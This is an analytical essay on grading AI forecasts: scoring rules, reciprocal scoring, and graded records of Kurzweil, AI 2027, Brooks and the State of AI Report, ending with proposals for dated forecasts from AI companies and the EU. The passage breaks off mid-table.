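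Graders who treat overlapping forecasts as independent will exaggerate the evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance of happening within two years, repeats the forecast annually until there are seven, and the event doesn't happen in the eight years they cover. Multiplying the seven 20% chances of a miss gives 1 in 78,125. But only four two-year windows fit into eight years without overlapping, and the chance of four misses at 20% each is 1 in 625. That is still strong evidence against the forecaster, but the chance is 125 times larger. To avoid the overlap, a grader can score every second forecast or ask each January for the chance that the event will happen in the coming year.

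A few separate windows still leave a lot to luck. Suppose ten independent events each have an 80% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 80% for each will still score worse than one who says 50% for each about 12% of the time, because that is how often six or fewer of the events happen. With 100 questions this almost never occurs, which fits the estimate in *the forecasting proficiency test* that it takes "on the order of 100 unique questions" to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. The writer took part in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that identified the first superforecasters, and recalls that building such a record took nine months.

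The outcomes of AI questions also tend to be correlated, because faster progress than expected pushes many of them the same way. Besides the Olympiad question, the 2022 tournament included questions about three AI benchmarks, and models beat expectations on all three.

| Result | Superforecasters gave it | Experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
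| MMLU benchmark | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If these were four independent results, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If they all reflect one surprise, that language models improved quickly, the figure is nearer 3 to 1, the typical ratio for a single row. The tournament's climate questions are a reason to prefer the smaller number. On those questions, the experts also expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, but they were further from the truth. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

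The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy so far and their views on long-term risks. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried about humanity's survival than the least accurate, so their records on near-term questions did not show whom to trust on distant ones.

### Reciprocal scoring for questions that resolve too late

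Nobody will be able to score a forecast about human extinction by 2100 in time to reward the forecaster. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) suggests scoring people on how well they predict each other's forecasts instead. The organisers divide forecasters with strong records into two groups, and each person predicts the median forecast of the other group. Closer predictions earn larger prizes.

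This can reward honest work, though it can also reward conformity. If a forecaster expects the other group to research a question carefully and report what it finds, her best guess about the group's answer is her own best guess about the truth. Karger and colleagues illustrate the risk of conformity with three people who must say how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and who win a prize if they all give the same answer. They could all do the research and say 500 million, but they would win the same prize if they all said zero without doing any. If everyone knows that at least one of them always does the research, and expects careful research to lead to one answer, the others have to do it too.

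Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions that would resolve within weeks, about matters such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to one of three conditions:

- 423 could win $100 for accuracy, which the researchers described to them as a Brier score.
- 428 could win $100 for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters.
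- 433 could win $100 in a random draw.

The main measure was the squared error of each person's middle estimate, rescaled so that lower is better. People rewarded for matching the panel predicted outcomes about as accurately as those rewarded for accuracy. Their median scores were −0.52 and −0.53, a difference chance could easily explain. People in the random draw did worse, with a median of −0.34.

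On a second measure, people rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse, but that measure is improper because it penalises honest uncertainty. For each question, it adds the squared distances between the true value and five percentiles of the forecast, and a lower total is better. In Karger and colleagues' example, someone gives percentiles of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees, the temperature turns out to be 75, and the total is 1,125. Answering 80 for all five would have claimed absurd certainty but scored only 125. In eight of the ten questions, people rewarded for matching the panel typically gave wider ranges than those rewarded for accuracy, which may explain the whole difference in scores.

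The experiment is also an imperfect test of the method. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, notes that participants predicted an expert panel's answers rather than each other's, which is closer to a related technique. The questions also resolved within weeks, so the panel had recent data to work from. Nobody knows whether predicting a panel works as well for events eighty years away.

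In a second study, two teams of top forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19 and how 13 policies would change them. The teams could not communicate, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. This shows that the method gives stable answers, but not that they are accurate. In August 2020 the combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths for that year, and the actual number was just under 379,000. The forecast for 2021 was about 110,000 deaths, but 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. In a later anonymous survey, 7 of 19 participants admitted sometimes reporting something other than their true belief, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

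The greatest weakness of reciprocal scoring is that a whole panel can be wrong together, and anyone who sees the mistake then scores worse for reporting it. If the tournament had used reciprocal scoring for the Olympiad question, a superforecaster who privately gave AI a 30% chance of gold by 2025 would have scored best by reporting the panel's 2.3%. Reporting 30% would have brought a penalty of 0.077, the squared distance from the panel's number, even though 30% would have received a better Brier score once AI won gold (0.49, against 0.95 for the panel's number).

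Private information causes the same problem. Karger and colleagues argue that in a large tournament somebody else will probably find any useful fact. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. The argument holds for an obscure article but not for an AI company's unreleased test results, which outsiders can't look up. An employee who knew those results would do best to ignore them when forecasting.

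The result also depends on who sits on the panel. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI risk, the concerned group put the chance of human extinction or collapse by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.12%. Two panels drawn from the same group would reward each other for answers near that group's figure. Karger and colleagues describe a variant by Scoblic and others that addresses this by asking forecasters to predict the answers of each school of thought. A concerned expert could then earn a good score by predicting the sceptics' 0.12% while still believing 20%, so the score would measure how well each side understands the other.

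## Grading predictions that were made in words

A scoring rule needs a probability, and most public predictions about AI don't include one. Someone has to decide afterwards whether the prediction came true, and that person's choices can affect the result more than the forecaster's skill does. For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions are 86% accurate by one count and 7% by another.

### A protocol for old claims

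1. Choose a complete source, such as a whole book or a year of posts, and take every prediction in it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers "the loudest public predictions about AI", and by August it counted 1 hit among 5 settled forecasts. That 20% tells us about loud predictions, because cautious ones rarely attract attention.
2. Copy the original wording and date, and don't improve either.
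3. Write the criteria before looking up what happened. They should say how late an event may be, and whether a prediction with three conditions has to meet all three.
4. Mark predictions that were already true, or nearly certain, when the forecaster made them.
5. Ask at least three people to grade independently. The forecaster shouldn't be one of them. Publish how often they disagreed.
6. List vague predictions and open ones separately. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades a well-known 2024 essay series, leaves the forecast of AGI by 2027 as "Open", although the author of the scorecard clearly has a view.
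7. Publish every verdict with a reason, and calculate the success rate under more than one rule.

The last step matters because the same verdicts can give very different success rates. Suppose a book contains 20 predictions. The graders find 6 too vague to judge, agree that 7 came true and 5 didn't, and disagree about the other 2.

| Treatment of the doubtful cases | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
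| Count vague and split predictions as true | 15/20 | 75% |
| Leave out the vague ones, count the split ones as true | 9/14 | 64% |
| Leave out the vague ones, count the split ones as false | 7/14 | 50% |
| Count vague and split predictions as false | 7/20 | 35% |

### Kurzweil's record

The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis reached the 86% by counting 127 of 147 predictions as correct, including 12 that were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. A blogger then checked the Wikipedia list of predictions that Diamandis had cited and found that 7% had come true. Stuart Armstrong, who also collected the AI predictions described earlier, asked volunteers to grade predictions from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They graded roughly as many of the predictions about 2009 right as wrong, and most of those about 2019 wrong.

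The 12 late predictions explain little of the gap between 86% and 7%. If they aren't counted as correct, the 86% falls only to 78%. Most of the gap must come from which predictions people graded and how strictly they read them. The 86% is Kurzweil's own tally of his predictions for 2009, not a grade of the Wikipedia list.

The fairest comparison is between Kurzweil's tally and that of Armstrong's volunteers, since both cover 2009. Kurzweil judged well over three-quarters of his predictions correct, while the volunteers judged about half correct. A gap of roughly this size is to be expected, because Kurzweil remembers what he meant and the volunteers had only the text. The volunteers' figure is more trustworthy because it comes from several people who weren't grading their own predictions. Getting about half right is also quite good for ten-year predictions about technology.

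Kurzweil's predictions about lifespan show how easily a grader can read a forecast too generously. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year. The actual annual gain was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the US. By 2016 he was giving 2029 as the date, so the deadline had moved back 18 years in 15 years. A lenient grader could still call the 2001 prediction directionally right because life expectancy kept rising.

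A strict success rate rewards safe predictions. The blogger who gave Kurzweil 7% gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mainly because Caplan makes very conservative predictions and bets against people who make rash ones. Both rates may be accurate, but we can't tell from them how much better Caplan would have done on Kurzweil's questions. The blogger gave no rate to John Naisbitt, another futurist on the list, because his predictions were too vague to score.

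### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

The scenario *AI 2027* is much better suited to grading. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) complained that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and filled the scenario with numbers and dates. It describes AI progress from 2025 to the end of 2027, by which time AIs have taken over coding and then become superintelligent.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) appeared in February. For each number, the authors estimated a pace of progress, where 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65% and judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule. Some of the individual results were:

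| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| When the leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Its lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The lead over rivals doesn't fit into a pace figure. The race was closer than the scenario described, which is neither faster nor slower.

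The 65% depends on the method of averaging. Grouping the predictions by subject and then averaging the groups gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These are higher because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. In a made-up example where all 7 computing predictions are at 100% and four other groups each have 2 predictions at 50%, the average is 73% by prediction and 60% by group.

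The authors prefer grouping because computing power would otherwise count for almost half of the grade. That reason is sensible, and grouping gave the less flattering figure. But they explained the choice alongside the results, and someone who wanted the scenario to look better or worse could defend whichever method suited them. Publishing the weights with the scenario would have settled the method before the results were known.

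An error in a graph can also change a forecast's grade. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that it can complete with a given chance of success. Progress on the 80% time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as a typical path from the forecasters' own model, or about on schedule. But the graph they had shared contained a mistake, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as the curve it showed, or about a third too slow. A grader who holds a forecast to its original wording should also hold it to its original graph, and report the intended forecast alongside as a correction. If the time horizon were the only item in one of five equally weighted groups, the choice of curve would change the overall average by nearly 8 percentage points.

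Graders can also disagree about the outcome. *Checking in on AI-2027* counts the SWE-bench prediction as nearly met, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% at the end of September 2025. It also credits Claude Opus 4.1 with 80% in August, while the scenario's authors used 74.5% for the same model. The higher scores probably come from a set-up in which the model makes several attempts and submits the best. The scenario didn't specify a set-up, so neither grader is clearly wrong. But *Checking in on AI-2027* is too generous when it describes the result as only a month late. The scenario came out in April and the target was for the summer, so a month was at least a fifth of the forecast period.

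The lowest grade caused the most confusion. The authors estimated that uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, had grown at only 17% of the predicted pace. The newsletter Second Thoughts treated this as the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland replied in the comments that they had mainly revised their estimate of the starting point. If, for example, they had expected uplift to rise from 1.3 to 1.5 and now think it rose from 1.1 to 1.3, it grew by as much as they predicted, but measured from the old starting point it didn't grow at all. The authors were still wrong about the level of uplift in 2025, but not necessarily about how fast it changes.

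### The later grades

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the pace to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% for its calculations. AI progress may have caught up, but the rise doesn't establish that, because the two grades cover different sets of predictions. The update removed old items, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025 and the computing figures for late 2025, and split the estimate of uplift into one for public models and one for internal ones. Removing SWE-bench probably raised the average, while removing the computing items may have lowered it. A cumulative record would have kept the expired predictions and their grades.

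AI Futures Project's biggest error was on public salience, measured by a survey of how much Americans think about AI. The survey showed no progress, and AI Futures Project wondered whether another measure would have been better, since AI does seem far more prominent than a year earlier. That may well be right, but people rarely question a measure that agrees with them, so it is fairer to leave the miss on the record and choose a better measure for the next forecast. The scenario also has the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and AI Futures Project was stricter about that section, grading it as more of a miss.

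In November, new estimates pointed in the other direction. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, the chance of such a large factor was below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast.

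Eleven days later, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue nearly the opposite. The 80%-success time horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as those the companies had measured on their own work. Both grades can be accurate, because one concerns the speed of research at Anthropic and the other concerns the length of real tasks that AIs complete reliably at two other companies. METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. METR's benchmark is the right measure for grading the original forecast, because that is what *AI 2027* forecast, but Naam's figures are better evidence about whether the benchmark measures what we want to know.

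Overall impressions tend to be more favourable than item-by-item grades. FutureSearch (2026), which worked on the timelines for *AI 2027* and had expected slower progress, wrote after a year that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had earlier described Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years. Scott Alexander, who wrote that post, also co-wrote *AI 2027*. FutureSearch is more persuasive because it revised its own earlier forecasts, but readers can't tell from either description how many predictions were wrong.

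### Does a pace figure turn a miss into a delay?

The authors used the February grade to move their dates later. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence lasts from January to December 2027, or from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would start after 21/0.65 = 32 months and end after 33/0.65 = 51 months, which gives the range the authors reported, late 2027 to mid-2029. Using the median of the individual predictions, 84%, gives May 2027 to July 2028. The choice of averaging method therefore changes the predicted arrival of superintelligence by almost a year.

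A calculation like this can't show that the scenario is wrong, because any pace above zero gives a date. At 10% of the pace, the takeoff would start in 2042. A critic could fairly call that figure a delayed-but-huge claim with a calculated date. The method does allow for another answer, since its first step is to judge whether events are roughly on track or "veering off in a different direction entirely", but it includes no way to recognise the second case.

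They also have a good reply. In a note added to the scenario in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were later. If so, they expected a pace somewhat below 1. FutureSearch shows the individual forecasts they published with the scenario in April 2025, so this is not an excuse they thought of only after falling behind.

The forecasters' own dates have also moved both earlier and later, whereas a rolling deadline only moves later. Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding slipped to late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought it forward to mid-2028 and listed the reasons, including METR's faster trend and the performance of Claude Opus 4.6. By August, his median was November 2027.

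The pace figure would become a real test if the authors added a few commitments:

- A list of predictions and weights that stays fixed from one grade to the next.
- A forecast of the next grade. A typical path from their model put the 80% time horizon at about three working weeks by the end of 2026. At 65% of the pace, that should happen around December 2027, and readers could check.
- A floor, such as 40% over two years, below which they would give up the scenario instead of stretching it.
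- A limit on the takeoff itself. Kokotajlo's median is that superintelligence will follow about a year after coding is automated, and Lifland's is about two years. They could say how many years without it would refute this part.

The most important limitation is that good grades for the scenario's 2025 predictions are only weak evidence for the takeoff at its end. A commenter on Second Thoughts objected that the scenario combines two stories, one in which AI improves much as before until early 2027 and one in which it suddenly takes over most office work. The first story can come true without the second.

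### Two yearly scorecards

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a table of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review it every year for 32 years. Most of the predictions say that something will happen no earlier than a given year. Such a prediction fails only if the event comes early, so being too optimistic can't make it wrong. Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. The share in 2025 was below 8.5%, and the prediction is safe even though Brooks (2026) concedes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that it was probably "wildly optimistic". The scorecard is good evidence that the promoters of 2018 expected too much too soon, but much weaker evidence of when these things will arrive. A few predictions also have a latest year. Brooks admits that one of these, a ban on human drivers in part of a major city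 between 2027 and 2031, is in grave danger of failing.

He also has a category called "hemming and hawing", for achievements that resemble what he said would take longer but differ from what people had promised. Waymo's taxis have no driver, yet people can send them instructions remotely, so he doesn't count them as truly driverless. That difference is real, but almost every technology arrives in a different form from the promise, so a sceptic who can use this category freely will seldom be wrong. To his credit, he dropped the objection for one prediction, that 50 large American cities would have driverless taxis no earlier than 2028. He now counts services like Waymo's, which makes that prediction more likely to fail.

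However, he graded that prediction as correct in mid-2026, along with six others whose dates fall between 2026 and 2028. Waymo had five cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026, so it probably won't reach 50 in 2027, but that is still a forecast, and a careful grader would wait until the date has passed. The newer predictions will be harder to grade because Brooks (2026) describes them as covering the coming ten years "without specific dates".

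The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous ones. Of 69 predictions since 2018, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48% if only full hits count, 57% if partial hits count as half, and 67% if they count in full. The choice matters far more for the 2025 predictions, where 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses give a rate of 20%, 45% or 70%.

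The report warns readers to treat its half-points with some suspicion, because its own authors award them. But a rule that gives no partial credit is harsh on detailed predictions. If a prediction has three independent conditions, each 70% likely, all three will be met only 34% of the time. The report's best defence is that it never edits the original wording and gives a reason for each verdict. It also argues, correctly, that 50% is the wrong baseline because most of its predictions concern unusual events, but it doesn't offer another.

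Of its predictions up to 2024, those about what AI companies would build and sell scored 75% with half-points, while those about investment and geopolitics scored 38%.

Benaich's latest set of nine predictions ends with "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that this is the only one without a definition. Lee contrasts it with a Forecasting Research Institute expert panel, which defined AGI as outperforming the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median date was 2050. Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 could come from different definitions. Unless Benaich defines AGI soon, he will be choosing the definition after he knows what happened.

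### What the surveys got wrong

Surveys avoid some of these problems because everyone answers the same questions with numbers. The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their careers and worried about AI, made predictions for the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Very small |
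| FrontierMath, extremely hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | Very small |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |

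Forecasters underestimated revenue more than anything else, so their errors outside benchmarks were not all exaggerations. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on old data from OpenAI, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, so they would still have guessed too low with the correct figure, which gives only $19.2 billion when tripled.

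The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangers. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would go from medium to high, and it did. A question about persuasion could not be scored because OpenAI deleted the category. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so a year of results did little to show which group to believe.

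Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI, but they weren't too cautious about technology in general. Both groups greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the machines captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

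In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, but OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Todd includes his own failures, such as giving a solution of this kind a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which makes the comparison more believable. However, it covers only one unusually fast period, and most of the forecasts missed the same unexpected progress. Forecasters who expected little effect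 on GDP and employment so far, including Todd, were right.

Todd's verdict on company leaders seems to conflict with AI Forecast Ledger, whose four misses include predictions by Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. The difference is mostly about lateness. Todd suggests that what the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. If so, many of their predictions came true late, and a grader who enforces the original deadline will count those as misses.

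### AI writing 90% of code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger lists this as a miss. Amodei later said that the prediction had come true inside Anthropic, so the verdict depends on whose code he meant.

| Reading | What a grader would measure | Verdict for September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Code everywhere | AI's share of all new code | Miss |
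| Code at Anthropic | AI's share of new code at one company | Possibly a hit, but only Anthropic had the data |

The first reading is the natural one because Amodei named no company, and a listener who worked as a programmer would have taken him to mean the whole profession. If he had meant only Anthropic, he could easily have said so. Under the second step of the protocol, the prediction counts as a miss.

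Even the narrower claim needs a definition of "writing". Suppose AI produces 9,000 lines of code in a month and people type 1,000, so AI's share is 90%. If 5,000 of the AI's lines are in scripts that someone runs once and deletes, its share of the remaining code is 4,000 out of 5,000, or 80%. Its share might be lower still if measured by the hours people spend planning and checking the code. A company that wants to claim 90% can usually find a way of counting that gives that figure.

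The miss should lower our trust in Amodei's dates more than in his view of where AI was heading, since AI has taken over a lot of programming. But the date was the striking part of the prediction, because many people in March 2025 already expected AI to write most code eventually and very few expected it by September.

### Defences after a failed prediction

Philip Tetlock spent years asking experts to predict political events, then went back to those who had been wrong. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he described seven defences they used to stay confident in the theories behind their predictions. All seven are easy to find in arguments about AI.

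| Defence | When it is fair |
|---|---|
| The conditions for my prediction weren't met | The original prediction stated the conditions |
| Something unexpected intervened | The forecaster can show that it had a large effect, and hadn't claimed near-certainty |
| It almost happened | The forecaster also admits which successes almost failed |
| I was just off on timing | The event has happened since, within a margin fixed beforehand |
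| Nobody can predict such things | The forecaster said so at the time, by giving a modest probability |
| It was the right mistake to make | The forecaster is defending a decision, such as a precaution, and not the probability |
| Something improbable happened | The forecaster gave a probability, and such surprises are as rare in their record as they should be |

AI Futures Project is a clear example of the first. In August 2026, its forecasters announced that their dates would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown. They admitted that they had been unclear about this. Their published notes had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, while some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming none. If governments slow AI down in 2027, the forecasters can fairly cite the condition to defend forecasts made after the announcement,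 but not earlier ones.

"Almost right" deserves more credit when the outcome comes with a measurement. Quebec voted in 1995 to stay in Canada by about one percentage point, so someone who had given independence a 50% chance could reasonably feel vindicated, unlike someone who had been certain of it. A SWE-bench score of 82% against a forecast of 85% is also a near miss. Anyone who excuses near misses should also treat narrow successes as near failures. For example, OpenAI's revenue of about $20 billion beat the forecast of $18 billion by a margin that a small slowdown would have erased.

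The defence that a forecast was "just off on timing" is the hardest to judge, because it is often true. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that, within a year, access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. The report graded this prediction as a miss in 2019. By 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls, but the report kept the grade on the grounds that a forecast must be able to be wrong about timing.

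Kurzweil's 12 late predictions are easier to defend than most. He made them about ten years ahead, so a delay of a year or two is 10% to 20% of the period, within the 30% margin that Mullins allowed for older forecasts. A grader could accept them under that rule if they applied it to all 147 predictions and counted events that came much too early as misses. The same rule would have extended Amodei's six months to just under eight, moving the deadline to November 2025.

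## Requiring dated forecasts from AI companies and advisers

Dario Amodei's forecast about code was hard to grade because nobody had made him say, in March 2025, whose code he meant or how sure he was. Public bodies can ask while the forecaster is still in the room. A legislature can question witnesses, a regulator can make forecasts part of a company's paperwork, and a scientific panel can collect them from its own members. Any of these bodies could adopt the same procedure:

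1. Set a few core questions that every witness or company answers with a probability and a date, so that readers can compare the answers. People can add questions of their own.
2. Publish the answers at once, or after a fixed delay if they contain secrets.
3. Name someone with no stake in the result to decide what happened, and pay them from public funds.
4. Print each source's record beside its next forecast, including its score, the score of a simple baseline, and the questions it declined to answer.

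Dated forecasts need not be expensive to collect. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited anyone to predict the year's benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion in an online survey.

### The EU's duty to estimate timelines

The EU already has a limited version of such a duty. Its AI Act places extra obligations on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice offers them a way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, or levels of dangerous capability. For each risk with such tiers, signatories must estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached, and explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

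| Part of a scorable forecast | What the Code requires |
|---|---|
| Event | Having a model above the highest tier the company has reached |
| Deadline | An estimated timeline, which may be a range of dates |
| Probability | Optional |
| Judge | The company, which must involve outside evaluators or justify not doing so |
| Publication | Full text to the EU's AI Office within five business days; a summary for the public, where necessary |
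| Record of past estimates | No check in the yearly review |

A company could meet a requirement for dated forecasts by writing "between 2027 and 2030", without saying how likely that range is to be wrong. METR's (2025) sample safety framework for companies has a better form, with blanks for the probability of passing the current tier within a given number of months and for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the date. A company that gives a 40% chance of passing the tier within 12 months would get a Brier score of 0.36 if it passes in that time and 0.16 if it doesn't.

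Companies also choose their own tiers, and the Code requires only one that the model hasn't reached. A company that sets its next tier very high can safely forecast that its models won't reach it for years. To prevent this, the AI Office could define one common tier for each risk and ask every company to forecast when its models will reach that tier as well.

The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons such as biological ones, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. At one forecast a year for each risk, a company would take 25 years to make the 100 or so forecasts needed to tell skill from luck. Companies must also describe how further development may change their models' capabilities over the next six months, and they usually have to update the report on their most capable model twice a year. If the AI Office asked for numbers in those descriptions,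 it could check many more forecasts and reach 100 sooner.

Someone would have to check the forecasts. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following the frontier of AI development, and they recommended a foresight unit. That unit could keep the records, and the Code gives it a reason to ask for them. Companies must leave a safety margin for possible errors when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the Code lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example of what to consider. A company can't know that accuracy unless somebody has compared its old estimates with what happened.

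### Scenarios without probabilities

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which summarises scientific evidence for governments, presents four OECD scenarios for 2030.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, with a lot of human help |
| Progress slows | Works as a useful assistant |
| Progress continues | Does many professional tasks that take people a month |
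| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks |

The report calls all four plausible but gives no probabilities. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the *International AI safety report 2026*, AI "could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically", which covers almost every outcome except AI getting worse.

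Scenarios help governments prepare for several futures, which is essential, according to the report, because of gaps in the evidence. But a government that can't prepare equally for all four scenarios needs to know which are more likely. The panel could agree on cut-offs between them, such as the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, and ask each member to divide 100% probability among the four scenarios.

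A member who has no idea could give each scenario 25%. On Brier's original scale, which adds up the squared errors for all the outcomes, that scores 0.75 whatever happens. Lower scores are better. A member who gives the four scenarios 5%, 20%, 45% and 30%, in the order of the table, scores 0.44 if progress continues but 1.24 if it stalls. Giving probabilities therefore doesn't require anyone to claim knowledge they lack, and it lets people who know something show it. The first scenario, in which capabilities stay largely unchanged after 2025, already looks very unlikely, since METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. Members who had given it 5% would be ahead of those who had given it 40%, but a panel that had only called it plausible would face no penalty.

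The report does look back at its previous edition, from January 2025, and says that developments since then have "largely remained consistent" with the rapid progress described there. It lists developments that fit, such as better agents and huge investments in data centres, but doesn't compare them with particular statements from the earlier edition, so readers can't count how many were right or wrong. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article on an interim update, is similarly vague about the following year, saying it will "likely" bring more advances in the same pattern if trends continue.

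The report already quotes a precise forecast from an outside source, so it could include others. The median forecast among experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute was that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. The panel could print a page of such forecasts from its own members in each edition and grade them in the next.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI was progressing towards an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI now aims to have the automated researcher by March 2028. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research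 Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and published the result.

OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate or limit the amount of direction. An AI that finished one in ten three-day tasks, with a researcher correcting it every hour, might qualify.

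Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how much its researchers use AI. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and AI agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, including time spent on runs that failed. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that these figures show how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

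The success rates are more relevant. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and found that success generally rose between January and July. However, in the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a human to intervene at least once. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. And because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, the July tasks differed from the January ones. If the tasks had become harder, the rise in success rates understates how much the agents improved.

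OpenAI may well have built something that deserves to be called an "intern", but the definition is too loose for outsiders to confirm it. A more precise definition can still be short. For example, METR's sample framework includes a tier for models that complete, with 50% reliability, realistic machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours.

There is still time to write grading terms for the 2028 goal. Harvey interpreted "legitimate AI researcher" as an AI that could handle entire research projects autonomously, while OpenAI now describes a researcher that can work under human supervision. A system could fit both descriptions, but a grader would need to know how much supervision OpenAI allows. The terms below are one possibility.

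| Part | Proposed terms |
|---|---|
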